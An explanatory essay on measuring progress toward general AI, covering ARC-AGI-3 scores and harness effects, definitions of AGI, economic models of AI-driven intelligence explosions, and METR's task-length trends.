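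ARC-AGI-3 tests almost the opposite, which is how well a system learns something when its existing knowledge is little help. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the median for that level.

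Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). By July the best score was 7.78%. In September Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, and in November Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 99.9%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later scored 100%.

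The foundation had thought that even an AI that could finish the games might need far more actions than a person. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, using the adapted software, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. People remain far cheaper, though. The 62.7% run cost $26,098, enough to pay human participants for about 2,000 attempts at a game at the foundation's rate before bonuses.

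ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, and it warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games are small, their rules never change at random, and each has a definite goal, while much ordinary work has none of these properties.

### One model, several systems

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the harness, the software around a model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness determines which tools the model can reach, what it remembers between requests and how it handles a long session. In the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. OpenAI's harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Human players remember their reasoning, so OpenAI's harness may be the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be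 able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

Zeng and colleagues got an even larger effect without changing any model. Their harness, Schema, has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. On the public set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. Some of the gain came from reruns, because the researchers repeated any game that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. Even so, the same model did poorly in one harness and almost perfectly in another, which makes it hard to assign a stage to a model on its own.

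Harnesses can also coordinate several agents. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made of static puzzles. Independent agents write and test solutions in separate workspaces, and a "refiner" inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22, which Frieder attributes to many complementary choices, none of them decisive. But all the agents run on the same general language model, so they are specialists only in their roles.

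A purer case would be a language model that sends chess positions to a chess engine and protein sequences to AlphaFold. The combination would be broad, and superhuman at both chess and predicting protein structure, though no single part would be. With enough parts, it could count as general if general intelligence is defined by the tasks a system completes. A definition based on learning would also require the combination to acquire skills that none of its parts had. Frieder's agents for ARC-AGI-3 do a little of this. They test guesses about an unfamiliar game and save confirmed rules and useful scripts in files, while the underlying model does not change.

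### Competing definitions of AGI

The phrase "human level" is part of the difficulty. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* objects that people differ enormously in every kind of mental work, and that an AI could be far above them in some kinds and below them in others. It reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no human has ever been able to do. Urban's definition, a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, has a similar implication. No individual can do everything that other people can, so a machine that met this definition would already be superhuman in breadth, and the middle stage would overlap with the last from the start.

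OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties AGI to something that matters outside a laboratory. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* objects that it is unclear which humans the system has to outperform and that the value of many jobs is hard to state. It adds that testers may not be able to measure any of this until companies have put the system to work, which law or ethics may delay.

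OpenAI and Microsoft needed a more definite definition of AGI, because Microsoft was to lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, a technology news site, their 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026) documents in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that this sum refers to profits, although Keep the Future Human and others give it as revenue. The difference is large, since a company can take in $100 billion and still lose money. According to The Decoder's account of the same report, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

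The profit test is a poor measure of intelligence. Profits depend on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a system can do, so a very capable model might never pass if competition kept prices low. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Previously, OpenAI alone could make that declaration (Fortune, 2025). The companies announced no criteria for the panel. In April 2026, they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technological progress, and Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies.

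Another approach, drawn from psychology, is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and test each one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) does this with ten equally weighted abilities, using a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-4 scored about a quarter of the total and GPT-5 a little over half, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Separate scores show where a system is weak, which a single verdict would hide. The total is less informative, because equal weighting lets a gain in mathematics offset a lack of memory, even though better mathematics can't make up for that in most jobs.

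Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends on which of these definitions is used. To be competent on Morris and colleagues' grid, it must do at least as well as half of skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Given its results in mathematics, science, programming and unfamiliar games, it very probably does, which would make it "Competent AGI". Read literally, OpenAI's charter sets a standard that Astra doesn't meet. Much valuable work is physical, such as nursing, construction and repair, and Astra can't do it. Even in desk work, it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests professional tasks.

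OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, evidently reads the charter more generously. "Welcome to the AGI era," he told reporters at Astra's release, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. Mollick considers only intellectual tasks that people do on a computer and requires an AI to match most human experts at most of them. He says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there and calls it "jagged AGI".

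### Whether the stages are still useful

There is a good case for dropping "AGI" as a threshold. A threshold is useful when crossing it brings many consequences at once, but AI's abilities are uneven, so their consequences arrive at different times. Astra reached the "Critical" danger level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety rules while its debugging score was still below the company's indicative mark for "High" capability in AI self-improvement. Anyone who waited for AGI before preparing for AI-run cyberattacks would have waited too long. The term also muddles predictions. In one survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median predicted date moved by 69 years when the question changed from machines outperforming people at every task to the full automation of labour. The Decoder observed that executives at OpenAI and Microsoft had called the term "pointless" or "nonsensical" while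 signing contracts that depended on it.

The three stages can still be a useful rough guide without sharp borders. Childhood and adulthood are useful words even though people grow up gradually, and a fifteen-year-old can be better at algebra than her parents but worse at judging risks. Someone who learned the three stages in 2015 would have correctly expected AI to become much broader and then much more skilled across that breadth. Both changes are still happening. The same general models that prove theorems now control robots and draft business plans, and their scores have risen on tests as different as Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3. The stages describe this direction fairly well, but they are a poor way to date an event and an even worse trigger for policy.

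Future results could still settle whether the middle stage exists. Claim 1 would gain support if AI's weakest abilities improved faster than its strongest, so that for some years it did most ordinary intellectual tasks about as well as a competent person. The gains of general models in robotics and freelance work fit this pattern. The claim would lose support if the strongest abilities kept improving faster. AI might then be far better than every mathematician and hacker but still need someone to tell it that a course is dull. Once it overcame the last such weakness, it would go from "not yet general" to superhuman without passing through a middle stage. Chan and colleagues consider the first part of this scenario possible. They think AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally, and that this would give society more time to respond.

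Existing tests are poorly suited to telling these patterns apart. Test-makers look for problems that current AI fails, and they retire a test when AI begins to pass it, so the results exaggerate first how weak AI is and then how fast it improves. A better test would give a random sample of ordinary work tasks to both AI and people who do them for a living.

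## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Several groups have taken equations that economists use to relate research effort to technological progress and applied them to AI. They study when AI that improves AI would make progress accelerate (claim 4) and how short that would make the step to superintelligence (claim 3). The equations identify the quantities on which an explosion depends, but they can't establish that one will happen, and nobody has yet measured most of those quantities well.

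Chan and colleagues describe the process behind the equations, in which AI systems enlarge a company's effective research staff as they take over more of its research. That staff builds better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again. Chan and colleagues focus on software, which includes algorithms, training data and methods as well as code. A company can use better software in its research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

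AI could do the work of millions of researchers. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate roughly 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). AI agents use about 500,000 tokens on research work that would take a person up to a day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow that this estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. Even the low figure of two million far exceeds the thousands of researchers at the leading companies.

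### Jones's equation

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here A is the level of technology, in this case how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ shows how much additional researchers help. Jones takes it to be at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Because β is above 0, the percentage growth of A declines over time if the human staff is fixed.

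AI changes this result by making labour depend on technology. Suppose AI can do all AI research as well as people, and a company has a fixed amount of compute, C, on which to run it. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, even without additional people or chips. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

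Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the long run, doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>r</sup>, and efficiency determines the size of the AI staff. If r is 1.5, efficiency rises by a factor of 2.8, so the larger staff completes the next doubling of effort in less time than the last. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.4, and each doubling takes longer than the one before.

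Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 in the usual notation and 1.2 in Ord's. Definitions of "explosion" also differ. Chan and colleagues use the word when years of progress take months or less, while Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. They call the milder condition, in which AI progress speeds up with all outside inputs held fixed, "self-sustaining acceleration".

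### A worked example

Suppose that software efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over all the research. The table shows how many times more efficient the software becomes in three cases: λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, λ = β, and λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4.

| Years after full automation | r = 0.67 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | about 38,000 |

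In the last column, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 4.1 years, when the software is 100,000 times as efficient as at the start. After about four and a half years, the formula gives an infinite value. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The equation must stop describing reality before then, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish only until they run out of food.

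After a year (the first row), the three cases differ by less than current estimates of AI efficiency do, so an observer could not yet tell which case applied or whether an explosion was coming.

Even with the low r in the first column, efficiency rises 23-fold in four years, so self-improvement still matters. The table also leaves out any immediate jump in speed when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand people. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of ordinary progress every year, even without further acceleration. Claim 3 could therefore be true even if r is below 1.

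Chan and colleagues get a much faster result than the example. In their calculation the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half, although their r is lower, at 1.39. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages from three fields of AI. (Because β is almost exactly 1, Ord's version of r also happens to be 1.39.)

Chan and colleagues get a faster result for two reasons. First, they start from software that doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, which is more than sixfold a year instead of threefold. That alone would cut the 4.1 years to about 2.4. Second, they use a larger gap between λ and β, which determines how strongly each improvement raises the growth rate. The gap is 0.39 in their calculation and 0.2 in the example, and this difference brings the time down further, to about 15 months. They arrive at 17 months because they let the first doubling take the full 4.5 months,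 make each later one about 76% as long as the one before, and add up nine doublings, although eight and a half would be enough.

So r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Their λ is also above Jones's limit of 1. Taken literally, this means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if extra researchers made their colleagues more productive instead of duplicating some of their work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same would lengthen the 15 months to about 21, which is still short.

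All these figures describe software progress alone. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to additional compute. If that is right and compute stays fixed, making software progress ten times as fast would make overall AI progress about five times as fast.

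### How well anyone knows r

In Jones's equation, if research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI used this ratio to estimate r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), with the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, with its lower end just above the threshold. The interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error.

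Ho and Whitfill's second method used OpenAI data from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency in language models roughly tripled. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, these figures give an r of about 0.96, which is below the threshold. Their first method, also applied to language models, gave a value above the threshold and nearly twice as high. A 2024 estimate from computer chess, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, is lower than both, at 0.83.

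Both methods miss some of the research effort. A count of papers on language leaves out researchers in other fields, such as those in computer vision who did much to develop the residual connections that language models rely on. Company data leave out academics. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including them would raise r, because staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in academia than at companies. Their efficiency figures are average growth rates, so they had to assume a constant rate of progress.

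A more serious problem is that compute was growing rapidly throughout the period. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains credited to software may have been possible only because of this growth. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues traced the sources of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, such as the switch to the transformer, account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else. If scale-dependent progress stops when compute stops growing, r in a software-only explosion would be lower than the historical estimates. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected more compute every year, and that they might have looked for different methods if the supply had been fixed.

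The equation may also fail when progress is this fast. Jones wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. It implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but some experiments take days and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The estimates of r are reason to take the possibility of an explosion seriously, but they are too weak to show that one is likely.

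### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need compute to run experiments as well as to think, but the substitution L = CA leaves out the experiments. In a standard economic model that Ho and Whitfill consider, research effort is the product of labour and experimental compute, each raised to a power equal to its share of spending. If experimental compute has a two-thirds share and stays fixed, research effort grows only with the cube root of labour, which divides r by three. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, all well below the threshold.

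That model makes an assumption about how far better thinking can replace experiments, which is still unknown. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing experiments more carefully, and the original condition, r above 1, still applies. If σ is below 1, scarce compute eventually caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find over time, in which case a fixed human staff could produce an explosion too.

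Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ. They collected 27 yearly observations of wages, compute prices, staff numbers and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ from how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they treated all compute as equally useful, σ was 2.58, so an explosion could go ahead. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

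Neither figure deserves much weight. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices, the favourable estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, though not by a statistically clear margin. They also had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that experiments made up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. The assumption weakens the pessimistic result most. It fixes the number of full-size experiments a company can run, so the data can't be used to estimate what happens when that number changes.

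There are other reasons to doubt that compute would stop an explosion early. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and better prediction would let them learn more from the same amount of experimental compute. The ratio of researchers to compute has also varied enormously without either becoming a hard limit. In the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought found this objection to the simplest bottleneck model "pretty compelling", but less so if progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models.

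The ceiling might also be high. In the same post, Davidson considers a case where σ is about 0.83, which makes labour and compute moderately complementary. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, but that would fit a year of progress into about twelve days. Such a bottleneck would prevent infinite growth but still allow a very fast takeoff.

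### Tasks that resist automation

If AI does nine-tenths of a project instantly and people take as long as before to do the rest, the project goes only ten times faster. Economists call this a Baumol effect. In a 2026 paper on past automation, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links" and argue that they limit explosive growth.

The tasks that aren't automated limit progress less if more work on the automated tasks can partly make up for less work on them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a formula for the ceiling on progress. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, automating 90% of research raises the ceiling tenfold, as in the simple example. With the moderate substitution that Tadepalli assumes, it raises the ceiling about 370-fold.

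In this model, an explosion can happen without complete automation if the human share of the work shrinks fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas. Tadepalli estimates how fast it shrinks from the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete, and calculates that each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting "capability returns", for which 1 is again the threshold, are 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI. If AI struggles with some short tasks, such as judging which result matters, the human share could stop shrinking long before the formula predicts.

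Cunningham and colleagues describe a related way for an acceleration to stall. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down again, which they call a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, such as in making existing models run faster, and least in designing new kinds of model.

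Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek reply to the weak-links argument in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The paper's mathematics also covers fields that help one another. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7% and chip research by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.7% and software research by 0.4%. Neither field would accelerate alone, because 0.7 is below 1, but they would accelerate together, because a 1% improvement in both would speed up research in each by 1.1%.

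Cunningham and colleagues point out another feedback loop, in which better AI earns a company more revenue to spend on chips and data. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if r for software alone is below 1, but the pace would then depend partly on factories and power stations, and the takeoff would be slower than in the software-only models.

### Training runs and generation time

Leading companies can take three months or more to train a new model, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation in which progress becomes ten times faster within 17 months. That calculation requires software efficiency to double in about two weeks by the ninth doubling. A three-month training run would span about six such doublings, so each new model would have to be about 64 times as efficient as the one that helped design it.

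Companies could avoid part of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training each one from scratch. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the same work could also take less and less time as the software improved, because algorithmic improvements have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient. Chan and colleagues think both approaches could help but don't know how much either one can.

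Ord shows that the length of these rounds matters even more than the usual equations suggest. In Jones's equation, improvement is continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice AI improves in rounds, whose length Ord calls the generation time. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, say a week, only a limited number of rounds fit into any given period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, even if every round squares the previous level of ability.

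Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if each round of improvement is shorter than the last by enough that infinitely many rounds fit into that time. In a model from 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Rounds lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. If the rounds do shrink fast enough, adding the same fixed amount of ability each time, however small, is enough to reach infinity.

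Ord doubts that generation times could shrink that far. A new method for making chips can take decades to develop, and better training methods take months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but those improvements would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate until AI could shorten the generations no further. It would then settle into steady exponential growth, much faster than today's, and finally level off.

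A fast takeoff is still compatible with this result, because it does not require infinite growth. Steady growth at machine speed could take AI from human level to superintelligence within months. However, the result undermines the practice of predicting the date of an intelligence explosion from the point where a curve becomes vertical.

### Limited data

Training also depends on data. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. People may also be unable to write useful examples for systems that know more than they do. Models avoid both limits when they learn from their own attempts at problems whose answers can be checked, as in mathematics and coding. Much of AI research suits this method too, since an AI can change a training procedure, run it and measure the result. In biology, feedback from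 the real world is slower, noisier and more expensive.

The data friction is therefore more likely to restrict an explosion to certain fields than to prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities useful in the wider economy. AI research can accelerate if only the narrow abilities improve, so AI could still advance slowly at everything that needs data from outside a computer. Claim 4 would then be true of AI research, but the general superintelligence in claim 3 might still be far off. Success in the narrow fields could also speed up progress in others, for example if AI researchers discovered how to make AI learn from much less data.

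### Cheaper AI or smarter AI

Under the substitution L = CA, better software increases the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. Ord points out that this describes an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would have had little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

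Ord regards the efficiency model as roughly a lower bound, because AI researchers could work on intelligence instead whenever that was more useful. This is reasonable once AI can do everything that human researchers do, which the model assumes from the start. Before then, making AI cheaper may achieve little, because the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research.

Tadepalli's model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. People become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and if capability alone improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks and gains no additional researchers.

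The capability returns of 3.45 are well above the threshold, but the efficiency returns are only 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew random values from the plausible range of every input, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. That figure depends on the ranges he chose, and the model leaves out compute for experiments, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, even though most popular accounts focus on how clever AI is becoming.

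Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research productivity rises when AI gets better, rather than counting researchers. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and assume that returns to research are about 1. Tripling software efficiency adds roughly seven points to the index, so progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point made research at least 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points. Even if the company's engineers were right that AI had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate, the gain would be only 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain overall. But the effect of each point has probably been increasing, so an average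 over the whole period may understate how close the newest models are to the threshold.

Intelligence has no natural unit, so researchers also have to choose a scale, and better data can't settle that choice. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. Whether AI progress is speeding up can therefore depend on which of two reasonable scales a researcher picks.

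### What measurements would settle the dispute

The most valuable measurement would be how quickly the computing power needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance is falling. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. The estimates he draws on range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Most are based on training efficiency, but the size of the AI staff depends on the computing power needed to run a trained model.

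Companies could also publish how much of their research spending goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the last of these. An easy way to learn about the compute bottleneck would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the staff alone achieved almost as much as doubling both, scarce compute would be a weak reason to doubt an intelligence explosion.

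Experiments would give better evidence than opinions. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also propose testing whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones, which is directly relevant to the two conflicting values of σ. Only a few companies have enough compute to run that test at the scale of the largest models.

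Ord wants companies to measure and report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Falling times would show that AI was removing delays as well as adding researchers. If they stopped falling, the level they reached would show roughly where the acceleration must end. He also cautions that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will continue to accelerate, because the returns may change at a level of ability that no system has yet reached. Small errors matter most near the threshold, where several current estimates lie. Better data that put r at 0.5 or 2, with compute held fixed, would bring the dispute much closer to an end than data that put it at 1.1.

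## Trends in computing power, task length and test scores

Nobody has a direct measure of how close AI is to matching people across most intellectual tasks, so people who argue that general AI is near (claim 2) extrapolate from things researchers can count, such as chips, test scores or the length of the tasks AI completes. The best-known trend line comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), techno-optimists cite METR's chart to show that AGI is close, and worriers cite it to show that the apocalypse is close, although its tasks come only from programming and AI research. Some popular charts are based on much less evidence. In August 2026 Elon Musk posted one that showed blue bars growing taller over time but, as Novak (2026) complained in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, had no vertical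 axis.

### How METR measures task length

METR's chart plots the time horizon of each leading model, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates instead. The AI model then attempts every task six times, with tools, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

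probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the length of the task and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which METR (2026) writes as h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

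A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. Models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average, so a model may do much better or worse on a particular task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who had never seen the project before, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the code would be quicker.

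*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported the first results in March 2025. It found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the estimate fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023 and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of that change came from the new tasks, which lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

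By then the models were close to the limit of what these tasks could measure. METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55 hours), and warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026 it published a revised chart with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a report in The Information, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

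### From 16 hours to a working month

Suppose the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, a little over ten times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach it. At 105 days per doubling, roughly the recent pace, that would take about a year. At seven months per doubling, it would take two years.

The time needed to reach a working month depends almost as much on the starting point as on the pace. At the faster pace, it would take 15 months if the true figure in March was 8.5 hours, but less than six if it was 55 hours. Six months after March, the faster pace would give about 53 hours and the slower one about 29. Astra's figure, a working week of 40 hours, falls between them. The figures are so rough that this is consistent with either pace, and the new chart uses different tasks from the old one.

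A model that fails half the time on month-long tasks is of limited use, so an 80% success rate may be a better standard. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, an 80% horizon of one hour, against 14 hours at 50%. METR had not yet published an 80% figure for Mythos when he wrote, so Todd estimated from its other test scores that it should be around six hours.

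| Starting point, early 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | At 105 days each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (Mythos, 50% success) | 3.4 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 6 hours (Todd's estimate for Mythos, 80% success) | 4.8 | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 hour (Opus 4.6, 80% success) | 7.4 | 2.1 years | 4.3 years |

The last two columns assume that both horizons grow at the same rate. METR has found the two trends very similar, but the longer horizon was 5.5 times the shorter one for GPT-5 and 14 times for Opus 4.6. These ratios come from different versions of the task set, so they don't prove that reliability is falling behind. If it is, the 80% dates in the table are too early.

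None of these dates is a date for general AI, because someone still has to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete to qualify. That decision can matter more than the measurements. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Kokotajlo had just cut the 80% horizon he thought AI would need for that from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. This removed 1.6 doublings from the forecast, about half a year at the pace he expected, without any change in the trend.

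### How solid the trend is

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and if the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than others, by about as much as individuals differ, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That kind of error would affect all models equally and leave the doubling time unchanged. The estimated doubling time would be biased if METR had given its hardest tasks to its best people, which the available data can't rule out.

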